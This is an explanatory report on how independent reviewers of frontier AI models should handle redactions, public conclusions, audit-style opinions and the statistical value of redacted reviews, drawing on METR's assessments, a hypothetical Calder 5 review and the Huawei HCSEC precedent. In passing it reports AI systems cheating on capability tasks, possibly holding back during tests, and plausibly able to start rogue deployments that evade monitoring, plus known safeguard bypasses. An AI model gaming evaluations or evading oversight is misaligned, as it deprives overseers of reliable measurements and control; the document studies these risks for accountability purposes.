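California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, it must describe the character and justification of any redaction, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require the developer to assess whether the redacted information is material.

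SB 53 does not permit redactions to avoid embarrassment or to protect the "other confidential business information" that Anthropic's policy includes. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a replacement summary that made 36 successes in 60 sound like two or three could cause Calder legal trouble if it appeared in a transparency report. The five-year rule also helps, because an investigator could compare the summary with the original.

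New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed "appropriate redactions" to protect public safety, trade secrets, the privacy of employees and customers, and information controlled by other laws. It required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. State officials could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it much closer to California's law, so the amended provisions may differ from these.

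Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework and to a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California law, the Code does not require developers to describe each redaction, so European readers may not know that anything is missing. But the AI Office has the full report from the time the model goes on sale, and can compare it with the public summary without waiting for a complaint.

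## Writing the public conclusion

Most people who read anything about the review of Calder 5 will read only the public conclusion, which may be a page long. Calder's marketing staff will quote whichever sentence sounds best, so the reviewer should put each limit next to the finding it affects.

### What to include, and in what order

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to report their scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The scope should include anything the auditors left out and why, such as a lack of resources or a refusal of access. They also cite a standard called AEF-1, which covers the evaluator's identity, the scope, the limits on access and the constraints on publication. Calder's reviewer could combine these lists in the following order:

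1. The claim judged, in the developer's words and with its definitions. If the developer weakened the claim during the review, readers should see both wordings.
2. The model version and the dates of the review. In May, METR specified that its review of Anthropic's section on automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.
3. The access received and refused. A list of what the developer provided doesn't tell readers what else the reviewer asked for.
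4. The reviewers, their conflicts of interest and the gaps in their expertise. METR admitted in the same review that it had not looked deeply into whether AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity.
5. The methods, in enough detail for another specialist with the same access to repeat the main steps.
6. The conclusion, and how confident the reviewer is in it.
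7. Unresolved disagreements, with the developer's reply. Reviewers may also disagree among themselves. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the main estimate in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was the judgement of most of the staff who worked on it.
8. The redaction statement.
9. The attestations the reviewer relied on, which findings would fail if they were false, and any that the developer refused to give.
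10. The event that would make the conclusion out of date.

Tying a conclusion's expiry to an event is more useful than setting a date because a developer can change the model the day after the review. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. This works only if the reviewer has written the assumptions down. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 listed conditions under which its argument would also cover later models, and METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunity for sabotage.

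Reviewers also have to decide what to publish when a measurement fails. In June, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

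METR published all three estimates and warned that none was a robust measurement. From the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, it still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. Readers could see that this conclusion depended partly on the developer's own figures. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate from its standard method, readers would have had far too much confidence in it.

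### Naming reviewers who need to stay anonymous

A reviewer who has read a list of working bypasses is a target for thieves, and one who criticises a popular product may be harassed. These are good reasons to withhold reviewers' names, but the public conclusion should still name their organisation so that readers can check its funding and past work.

The public version can give each anonymous reviewer's role, relevant experience, employer and conflicts of interest, and the evidence they saw. Readers can judge whether a reviewer was qualified from "a Thornbeck employee who has tested web servers for ten years and read every bypass report", but hardly from "an independent expert". In a small field, the fuller description might identify the reviewer, so a colleague should try to guess the name before publication.

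A named person should sign the conclusion and take responsibility for it. International auditing standards similarly require the audit report of a listed company to name the partner in charge, except in rare cases where this would seriously endanger that person. If any reviewers are anonymous, a trusted outsider could check their identities and conflict-of-interest declarations.

### What a redaction statement must say

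A redaction statement should answer six questions:

- How many passages are missing, and what kind of information do they contain?
- What are the grounds for withholding each one?
- Who asked for each redaction?
- Who has read the full text?
- Does the reviewer agree with each redaction?
- Is any of the missing information material, and to which finding?

The reviewer should answer these questions for both the developer's release case and the review itself, because either document may be redacted. Both may also be free of redactions even when much of the evidence is secret. METR reported in May that Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's review, and that the section under review contained no redactions METR had been asked to comment on. But METR also disclosed that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence. Otherwise, readers might have assumed they were seeing all the evidence.

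A statement that redactions were immaterial can easily mislead, because a reviewer who has seen all the evidence can truthfully write that the cuts didn't change the conclusion, however much evidence the public has lost. In a LessWrong comment about an earlier evaluation, apparently of GPT-5, METR employee Lucas Sato listed some of the material cut after OpenAI's review, including details of the assurance checklist and longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He added that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions or tone. This reassures readers that OpenAI didn't change the verdict, but they still can't tell whether the missing details would have helped them judge it.

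METR handled material redactions better in November. It disclosed that Anthropic had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's acknowledgement that its own report did not make the evidence transparent. Readers still couldn't check the estimate, but they knew what kinds of evidence were missing.

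A redaction statement should also cover passages that the developer has rewritten. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included the caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The omission of this uncertainty from the public version therefore deserved a mention, even if no individual fact was missing.

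### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows how much a short redaction statement can leave out. METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving.

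METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the project silently. Each company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, but none could veto the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before planned publication, as notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

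METR says in one sentence at the top that there were no important redactions except where noted. A long footnote explains that METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR called this "a subjective judgment call". Companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but METR did not consider those cuts important enough to mention individually.

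The statement doesn't give the number of cuts or make clear whether METR considered their combined effect. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in a conclusion (odds of 9 to 1), and ten missing facts would each independently reduce those odds by a tenth. None of the facts would matter much alone, but together they would reduce the odds to 9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.1 to 1, and the reader's confidence to about 76%.

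Whether a fact is "important to our conclusions" also depends on which conclusions METR chose to draw. An insurer might want to know which of the four companies monitored its agents least carefully. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so a fact that would answer the insurer's question could still count as unimportant to METR's conclusions.

The right to withdraw silently is a bigger problem. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and withdrawn, the redaction statement would still be true. There is no public evidence that this happened, but the company with the worst findings would have had the most reason to withdraw. If it did, the published results could make the industry look safer than it was.

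METR says it accepted these terms because it depends on good relationships with the companies. This affected its decision to let them leave silently and its choice of which redactions to oppose. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions but wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by an evaluator who had just run a similar exercise with several companies, complains that evaluators have to justify in advance everything they want to publish.

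The footnote deserves more prominence because it is much more informative than the official statement. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written for its supporters, praises the project for bounding risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". That may be a fair comparison of access and analysis, but someone who read only that sentence would not learn that companies could withdraw without readers finding out. METR could have fixed most of this by disclosing that option in the redaction statement, along with the number and kinds of cuts.

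### The approval note on GPT-5.6 Sol

Less than six weeks later, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed in a note at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. OpenAI had taken part in the Frontier Risk Report without any right to approve it, so readers can't infer the terms of a review from the names of the organisations involved.

METR said in a footnote that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It added that the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidentiality and intellectual property issues, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR nevertheless told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

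Other reviewers should disclose both the legal right and whether their conclusions changed, as METR did. If METR had disclosed only the legal right, readers might have assumed that OpenAI had rewritten the post. Without knowing about that right, they wouldn't have known that METR's conclusions were unchanged only because of OpenAI's restraint, which OpenAI might not show if a finding were really damaging.

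### Opinions borrowed from financial auditing

Financial auditors use a small set of standard opinions, so readers can recognise a bad one without studying the audit. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705 (Revised)*, which many countries adapt, sets the rules for departing from a clean opinion. The Irish version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), requires auditors to decide whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and how far the problem extends.

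A problem is *pervasive* if it affects many parts of the accounts, a substantial proportion of them, or disclosures that are fundamental to understanding them. The table shows the resulting opinions, with a possible equivalent for Calder 5.

| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | Typical wording | Calder 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "unmodified" | The auditor has enough evidence and finds no material misstatement | The accounts give a true and fair view | The evidence supports all three of Calder's claims |
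| Qualified | A misstatement, or the possible effect of missing evidence, is material but not pervasive | The accounts give a true and fair view "except for" the problem described | The evidence supports the release case except for one limited point |
| Adverse | The auditor has enough evidence and finds misstatements that are material and pervasive | The accounts do not give a true and fair view | The safeguards fail so often that Calder's argument for release collapses |
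| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence, and the possible effects are material and pervasive | The auditor does not express an opinion | Calder withholds the version without refusals and the bypass record, so the reviewer cannot judge the case |

An adverse opinion requires evidence. If Calder refuses access, the reviewer can't conclude from the refusal alone that Calder 5 is dangerous, but can disclaim an opinion and explain why. An auditor who disclaims for lack of evidence must replace the statement that the accounts "have been audited" with one that the auditor "was engaged to audit" them. A similar rule would stop Calder from advertising that Calder 5 had been reviewed when its own refusals had made the review impossible.

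The IAASA standard also covers what auditors should do if management restricts their work after they have accepted the job. They ask management to lift the restriction. If it refuses, they normally tell the board and look for the evidence elsewhere. If they can't get it, they qualify the opinion, unless the possible effects are pervasive. In that case they withdraw if that is practicable and legal, and disclaim an opinion if it is not. Before withdrawing, they must tell the board about any misstatements they found that would have changed the opinion. Calder's reviewer could put the same steps in the contract.

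### Where the comparison fails

An audit opinion depends on what the auditor saw, so a reviewer who has read everything could give an unqualified opinion on a release case even if the public can read only a tenth of it. When accounts leave out required information, the auditor normally has to describe the omission and, if practicable and lawful, print the missing information. A safety reviewer can't print a working exploit, so whatever the opinion is, readers also need a redaction statement describing what they can't see.

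The standard opinions also don't cover the case where a conclusion is probably right but the developer's argument for it is poor. METR reached that verdict in May on Anthropic's section about automated research. An "unqualified" opinion would have hidden the weak argument, and an "adverse" one would have implied that the model was dangerous. Calder's reviewer should judge the claim and Calder's evidence for it separately, as with the grades for individual objections.

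Whether a fault is "pervasive" is also a poor guide to how much it affects safety. An accounting error in a tiny subsidiary usually does limited damage to the accounts, but a bypass in one filter may defeat the whole case for release. The reviewer should ask how much the release depends on the faulty part.

Auditors who give an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. This rule is too strict for safety claims. If Calder withheld its bypass record, the public would still benefit from knowing that the model had failed to complete a network attack. But Calder would quote that favorable finding, so the public conclusion should state the overall verdict first.

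Annual accounts mostly describe a year that has ended, while a release case predicts how a model will behave with future users and attackers. An opinion on Calder 5 might therefore become wrong if the developer later changes its software, whereas an accountant's opinion on last year's accounts would not.

### Two conclusions about Calder 5

Suppose the reviewer is Thornbeck, an imaginary nonprofit. Calder has repaired the bypass that worked in 36 of 60 attempts. It can't completely block the other known bypass without also blocking legitimate security work, so it monitors for people using that one and closes their accounts. Calder has replaced its patching claim with the weaker claim that its monitoring stops these people before they get much exploit code.

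Thornbeck agrees with the weaker claim, largely because of how quickly Calder closes the accounts. The public version omits that figure and eight other passages. Only the figure is material. Here is a poor version of the conclusion:

> Thornbeck, an independent nonprofit, has completed a six-week review of Calder 5. Calder gave us extensive access to its model, documents and staff. Our experts sent thousands of requests and ran demanding simulated attacks. Calder worked with us constructively and strengthened its safeguards in response to our findings. We found no evidence that Calder 5 can attack a network unaided. We agree that its safeguards are effective and that known bypasses are under control. We withheld a small amount of sensitive detail for safety reasons. These redactions did not affect our conclusions.

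A good version takes more space:

> Calder claims that Calder 5 cannot take over a simulated company network unaided, that its safeguards let through fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary requests for exploit code, and that its monitoring stops people using a known bypass before they get much of that code. We reviewed version 5.0.3 from 6 April to 15 May. We received the release version, a version without refusals, the bypass record and private interviews with staff. Calder refused access to the model's activations, so we could not use them to check whether it held back during tests. Thornbeck sent five reviewers. Calder paid us a fixed fee, and we do no other business with it. Our two web security specialists are anonymous because they know working bypasses. Our director, Maya Lindqvist, takes responsibility for this conclusion. The model completed none of 100 simulated attacks lasting up to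 20 hours each. The safeguards let through 45 of 3,000 ordinary requests at first, and none of 3,000 new ones after Calder retrained the filter. One known bypass still works in 9 of 60 attempts. Our opinion is qualified. Except for the possible effects of the missing activations, the evidence supports Calder's three claims. Calder also claimed at first that no serious bypass remained unpatched, but withdrew the claim, which was false. We advised Calder to postpone the launch until the remaining bypass stopped working, and it declined. This version omits nine passages. We withheld five because they contain exploit detail. Calder asked us to withhold two about its filters and one about its monitoring, for security, and one that identifies customers, for privacy. Our two security specialists read all nine, and Calder's board read the four that Calder asked us to withhold. We agree with every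 redaction except the one about monitoring. That passage is material because it gives the time Calder takes to close an account, and without it readers cannot judge whether an attacker has minutes or days. We agree that the exact time should stay secret, but think Calder could safely publish a range. The other eight passages are not material, alone or together. We rely on Calder's attestation that its bypass record is now complete. This conclusion lapses if Calder changes the model, its safeguards or its monitoring, gives the model new tools, or learns of another working bypass.

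Thornbeck could defend every sentence in the poor version, but most readers would come away with a false impression. The table compares the wording.

| Poor version | Good version | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| "Extensive access" | Lists the access and discloses a refusal | The missing activations weaken the finding about network attacks |
| "No evidence" | None of 100 attacks, up to 20 hours each | Readers can judge how hard Thornbeck looked |
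| "Strengthened its safeguards" | Gives the 45 failures and the withdrawn claim | The poor version turns Calder's mistakes into praise |
| "Under control" | One bypass works in 9 of 60 attempts | Many readers would assume that no known bypass still worked |
| "A small amount of sensitive detail" | Nine passages, with their kinds, grounds and readers | Readers can see that Calder requested four of the redactions |
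| "Did not affect our conclusions" | One passage is material | Thornbeck saw the figure before reaching its conclusion, but readers can't use it to check Thornbeck's judgement |
| No disagreements | Calder rejected the advice to postpone | Readers learn that Thornbeck did not endorse the launch date |
| No expiry | Lists the events that end the conclusion's validity | Calder can't fairly apply the result to a changed model |

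Calder will probably write its own summary for the launch announcement, and it may look much like the poor version. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary of an audit with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair. Thornbeck should refuse to attest to any summary that leaves out the working bypass or the material redaction, and the contract should let Thornbeck say publicly that it refused.

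## How much a redacted conclusion can support

Imagine a bank deciding whether its programmers may use Calder 5. It has read Thornbeck's public conclusion but can't see the nine missing passages, the transcripts or the bypass record, and it needs to work out how much the conclusion should change its mind.

### What readers take on trust

If Thornbeck had published everything, the bank's security staff, academics and Calder's rivals could all check the review for mistakes. With a redacted conclusion, the bank has to trust that Thornbeck was competent to recognise a flaw, had access to the places where one might be, and was free to report it. A weakness in any of these is enough to make the conclusion unreliable. For example, even a brilliant reviewer with full access is little use to the public if Calder can rewrite the report.

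Readers lose the most from redaction when the evidence is ambiguous. Any competent reviewer who watched a bypass work in 36 of 60 attempts would report the same number. But METR wrote in November that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it. Readers of that assessment had METR's interpretation but could not form their own.

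Anthropic says it aims for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company itself does. Even if it succeeds, everyone else will still understand those systems less well than the evaluators do.

### Three claims that sound alike

"We found no serious flaw", "there is no serious flaw" and "the release is acceptable" are different claims, but a careless reader could take them to mean much the same thing.

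Thornbeck can establish that it found no serious flaw by describing its work accurately. To conclude that none exists, a reader also has to know how likely Thornbeck was to find one. The 3/*n* bound gives an upper limit on how often a filter fails on ordinary requests, but there is no such formula for the number of faults that nobody thought to test for.

Whether the release is acceptable depends on how much damage a flaw would do and who would bear it. Suppose there is a 7% chance that Calder 5 has a flaw that would do $200 million of damage to other people, and that a one-month delay costing Calder $10 million would let it find and fix the flaw. The expected damage is $14 million, so the delay is worthwhile. If the flaw would do only $100 million of damage, the expected damage is $7 million and the delay costs more than it saves. Calder may prefer to launch in both cases, because it would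 pay for the delay while other people would bear the damage. Thornbeck judged Calder's evidence separately from whether the release was acceptable, accepting most of the evidence but still advising Calder to postpone the launch.

### What a clean report is worth

Some invented numbers show how much a reader should learn from a clean report, meaning one that finds no material flaw. Imagine 1,000 releases, of which 200 have a material flaw. Reviewers examine them all, catch 70% of the flaws, and raise a false alarm about 5% of the sound releases. They therefore give correct warnings about 140 releases and false warnings about 40. The other 820 get clean reports, although 60 of those are flawed. The same result comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

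P(flaw | clean report) = (0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 7%

The table shows how the answer changes with the reviewers' access and the developer's control over publication.

| What the public sees | Flawed releases | Sound releases | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review took place | 200 | 800 | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| Clean report, reviewers catch 70% of flaws | 60 | 760 | 60 ÷ 820 ≈ 7% |
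| Clean report, reviewers catch 30% | 140 | 760 | 140 ÷ 900 ≈ 16% |
| Clean report, reviewers catch 70%, but developers edit half of the adverse reports to read as clean | 60 + 70 = 130 | 760 + 20 = 780 | 130 ÷ 910 ≈ 14% |
| No report, though reviewers examine every release and developers veto all adverse reports | 140 | 40 | 140 ÷ 180 ≈ 78% |
| No report, reviewers examine only half the releases, nobody knows which, and developers veto all adverse reports | 100 + 70 = 170 | 400 + 20 = 420 | 170 ÷ 590 ≈ 29% |

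Reviewers could truthfully write "we found no material flaw" whether their access was good or bad. But if weak access cuts the detection rate from 70% to 30%, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 16%.

How likely a flaw seemed before the review also matters. Someone who started out believing that half of all such releases were flawed should still put the chance that this one is flawed at 24% after a clean report from the better reviewers. So two people who trust a reviewer equally can read the same conclusion and reasonably disagree about whether to use the model.

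### When the developer can edit the findings

Now suppose the reviewers have good access, but developers soften half the adverse reports until they read as clean. The chance of a flaw after a clean report rises from 7% to 14%, nearly as bad as if the detection rate were cut to 30%. A developer could give reviewers every log and document they asked for and still remove most of the public benefit by controlling the text. If developers softened every adverse report this way, all 1,000 releases would appear clean and the chance would go back to 20%, so the public would have learned nothing from reviews that taught the developers a lot.

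If reviewers can disclose the edits, readers can separate the 820 unaltered clean reports from the 90 altered ones. The chance of a flaw is 7% in the first group and 78% in the second. Without revealing any technical details, a reviewer could restore most of the lost information by adding one sentence saying that the developer changed an adverse finding.

### What silence means

A veto has a different effect because the vetoed report is never published. If readers know that reviewers examine every release and that developers veto every adverse report, they can infer from a missing report that the release is probably flawed, though not what the flaw is. Of the 180 releases with no report, 140 are flawed.

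The veto hides much more if reviewers examine only half of the releases and readers don't know which half. Now 500 releases have no report because nobody reviewed them, and another 90 have none because developers vetoed it. A reader who sees no report for a release should put the chance of a flaw at 29%, not much above the 20% they started with.

If reviewers announce each review when it starts, readers can distinguish the 500 unreviewed releases, which each have a 20% chance of a flaw, from the 90 with missing reports, which each have a 78% chance. The announcement contains no secrets and costs almost nothing. It has to come before anyone knows the result, because a developer that could block it after seeing bad findings would do so.

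METR handled the risk of a hidden veto well in its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, published in May 2026. Anthropic had a general right to veto the review but let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had used the veto, outsiders could have noticed and asked why. By contrast, the companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could withdraw without readers learning that they had taken part.

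A report may also be missing because it is late. If one clean report in ten is late for innocent reasons, the group of releases without a published report grows by 82, 6 of them flawed, and the chance that a release in that group is flawed falls from 78% to 56%. The announcement should therefore include a publication date, and the reviewer should be free to say whether it caused any delay.

### Where the detection rate comes from

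The example treats the 70% detection rate as known, but no one knows the real figure for any AI reviewer. The natural way to measure it is to plant known flaws and count how many the reviewers find. Anthropic did something similar when it gave its own auditors models deliberately trained to behave badly. The auditors succeeded, but METR thought this was weak evidence that they could find subtle problems, because the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger.

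Small samples limit what a redacted conclusion can support. If reviewers found seven of ten planted flaws, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%.

The rate also depends on whether the developer is cooperating. Suppose 150 of the 200 flaws are honest mistakes, of which reviewers catch 80%, and developers are hiding the other 50, of which reviewers catch 40%. The overall rate is still 70%, but reviewers miss 30 flaws of each kind. Hidden flaws are therefore a quarter of all flaws but half of those that remain after a clean report, and they may well be the worst ones.

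When METR announced its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, it said that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". METR didn't suggest that Anthropic had tried to do this. The review shows that informed outsiders found the argument convincing, assuming the developer was honest with them. That is a narrower claim than that an independent body confirmed the risk is very low.

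Some answers would be hard to check even with much better access. METR asked whether any employee had reported wrongdoing connected with the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of the company breaking its safety policy in relation to sabotage. That could be true even if a worried employee had kept quiet or gone to a journalist instead.

### Small teams and repeat business

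METR has six people inside Anthropic. In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier AI laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and calls everything outside the areas they reach "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

A small team can find vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* reports that one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Readers of such a result most need an estimate of how many remain.

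Two testers working separately can estimate how many vulnerabilities remain unfound, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one tester finds ten vulnerabilities, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second tester found four of the first tester's ten, so they probably find about 40% of all vulnerabilities. If eight is 40% of the total, there are about 20. The testers have found 14 between them, which leaves about six. If the testers think alike, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

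Repeat business affects how willing a reviewer is to raise an alarm. METR lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and systems in just over a year. It also reports raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need Anthropic to keep giving it access. A reader commenting on the Substack version of METR's Frontier Risk Report wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

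Repeat business can do damage without anyone being dishonest. Suppose reviewers become slightly more reluctant to criticise, so that false alarms fall from 5% to 2% but the detection rate falls from 70% to 50%. Developers will see fewer unfair criticisms, so the reviewers will look more accurate to them. Yet the chance of a flaw after a clean report rises from 7% to 11%. Banning repeat business would be a poor solution, because returning reviewers learn where to look, which raises the detection rate. It would be better to have a second organisation occasionally review the same developer and to compare the two sets of findings.

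### Unverified fixes and later models

When a report says that the reviewer found a flaw and the developer fixed it, readers should treat the fix as the developer's claim until someone repeats the attack. The patches OpenAI reported after its summer 2026 pilot are an example. Such a report can seem more reassuring than a clean one, because the reviewer evidently looked hard, but the fix may not work. Suppose developers claim to have repaired everything in the 180 adverse reports, and a quarter of the repairs to the 140 real flaws fail. Then 35 of the 180 releases, or about 19%, are still flawed, which is nearly the same share as if nobody had reviewed them.

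Corrections to documents need checking too. METR based the second versions of its March and May reviews on changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised a further review if the published changes materially affected its opinions. Other reviewers should make the same promise, because otherwise a developer could get a favourable opinion of a text it never publishes.

A conclusion can also become outdated while remaining true of the model reviewed. When METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May, it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. A customer who reads the report at the end of the year will be reading about older models.

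### The Huawei precedent

For a decade, Britain tried to get public assurance from secret evidence about Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that the country didn't fully trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the government and the company. Huawei owned the centre, and staff there examined the company's products and source code to manage the risk of using its equipment in national networks.

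An Oversight Board reported on the work each year from 2014. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government and the telecommunications companies that used the equipment. The public couldn't inspect the source code and had to rely on the board's judgement.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later the board could offer "only limited assurance" of this. It explained in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, that the problems had come to light because the oversight arrangements were working properly.

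The board found more technical faults the following year. Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the board ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause. The board was careful to claim only what its evidence supported, although blaming spying would have drawn more attention than blaming bad engineering.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* again gave limited assurance. Huawei had made limited progress on the earlier faults, and the board judged the company's proposed remedies inadequate. The board added that its verdict didn't mean British networks were more vulnerable than the year before. Every member agreed to the report, including the Huawei executive, and the board said there was no confidential annex, so readers had its full analysis.

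AI reviewers could copy several features of this arrangement. The board asked Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. The auditors had the same high security clearance as the centre's staff, and the board published their complaints. One complaint, in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), was that Huawei had delivered six of nine hardware requests late. The auditors didn't judge the technical work, which the NCSC assessed separately. The NCSC also chose which products the centre examined, and when a contractual matter limited that choice in practice, the board objected publicly.

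The centre also checked that it was examining the right code. The NCSC expected to be able to link the source code in Banbury to the products in British networks, because a review of that code would not apply to equipment running different code. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei met this requirement for eight versions of its products and promised to meet it for all official releases sold to British carriers from December. An AI reviewer has the same difficulty in showing that customers get the model it tested.

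The staff also re-examined repairs. In 2019 they found critical vulnerabilities in fixed-line network equipment, caused by particularly poor code. Huawei rewrote some of the code, and the centre then searched the new version for further vulnerabilities. Another repair replaced an outdated operating system on a very large number of circuit boards. Huawei and the network companies had updated or replaced 17% of the boards by the end of 2019. By the end of 2020 they had updated or replaced another 35%, and 23% had reached the end of their supported life. The remaining 25% still needed work, even though the solution had been known for years.

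All this took more people than AI reviewers usually have. In 2019 the centre examined 42 individual products and four larger network installations, and it ended the year with 39 staff. AI models also change faster than telephone equipment, and no one can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. But an AI reviewer can ask a developer to freeze a version for six weeks.

The favourable verdict of 2016 is a reason for caution. By 2020 the board was describing "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, and some of these probably existed in 2016. If so, a reviewer with source code, cleared staff and government backing had missed their significance for years.

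Unlike most AI reviewers, the centre also had an audience with power over the company. Its board reported to the National Security Adviser, included Huawei's customers among its members, and left the decision about acceptable risk to the government. In July 2020 the NCSC advised network operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because new American trade rules threatened its ability to provide enough assurance about them. The advice didn't depend on finding a new flaw, only on the judgment that the old assurance might no longer hold.

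### Whether restricted review earns its credibility

Supporters of restricted review compare it with having no outside review. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that METR's access to Anthropic was the best news he had seen all week and exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. The table's invented numbers partly support him, because even the worst clean report leaves a lower chance of a flaw than no review does.

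The strongest argument on his side is that reviews can be useful without publication. In the example, reviewers warn developers about 140 real flaws, which the developers can fix before launch even if they veto every report. METR's 2025 review led Anthropic to find a mistake in what it believed about its own training, and that would have been useful even if METR had published nothing.

Critics worry that people who read a clean report may drop their own safeguards. Suppose the bank has its own checks, which would prevent half of the harm from a flawed model. With no outside review, its chance of harm is half of 20%, or 10%. If the developer could edit adverse findings, and a clean report persuades the bank to drop its checks, the chance rises to 14%. The review has then made the bank less safe, even though the reviewer was honest and the report was informative.

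Governments might likewise postpone a law because the companies already have independent evaluators. An opinion piece in the Financial Express compares this arrangement to a drug company that funds a trial, picks the investigators, decides which findings to publish and then tells patients that the trial was independent. Krell makes a related objection to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined procedures, so the comparison gives six people a reputation they haven't had time to earn.

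METR acknowledged that the Frontier Risk Report "was not designed to provide robust accountability". But a company's customers are more likely to see "independently assessed by METR" than a warning in a footnote.

On balance, developers should keep inviting reviewers in, because the problems fixed privately as a result are enough to justify the work. But readers shouldn't relax their own precautions because of a favorable report unless they know that the reviewer could have published an unfavorable one. Krell would rather METR had access than not, but he wants people to treat the result as a pilot and Anthropic to add reviewers as its models become more capable.

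### A second opinion on the redactions

The Financial Express piece suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold when publication might cause harm. The evaluator would keep control of the technical conclusions, and the public record would still state the reasons for the redactions and whether there was any material disagreement.

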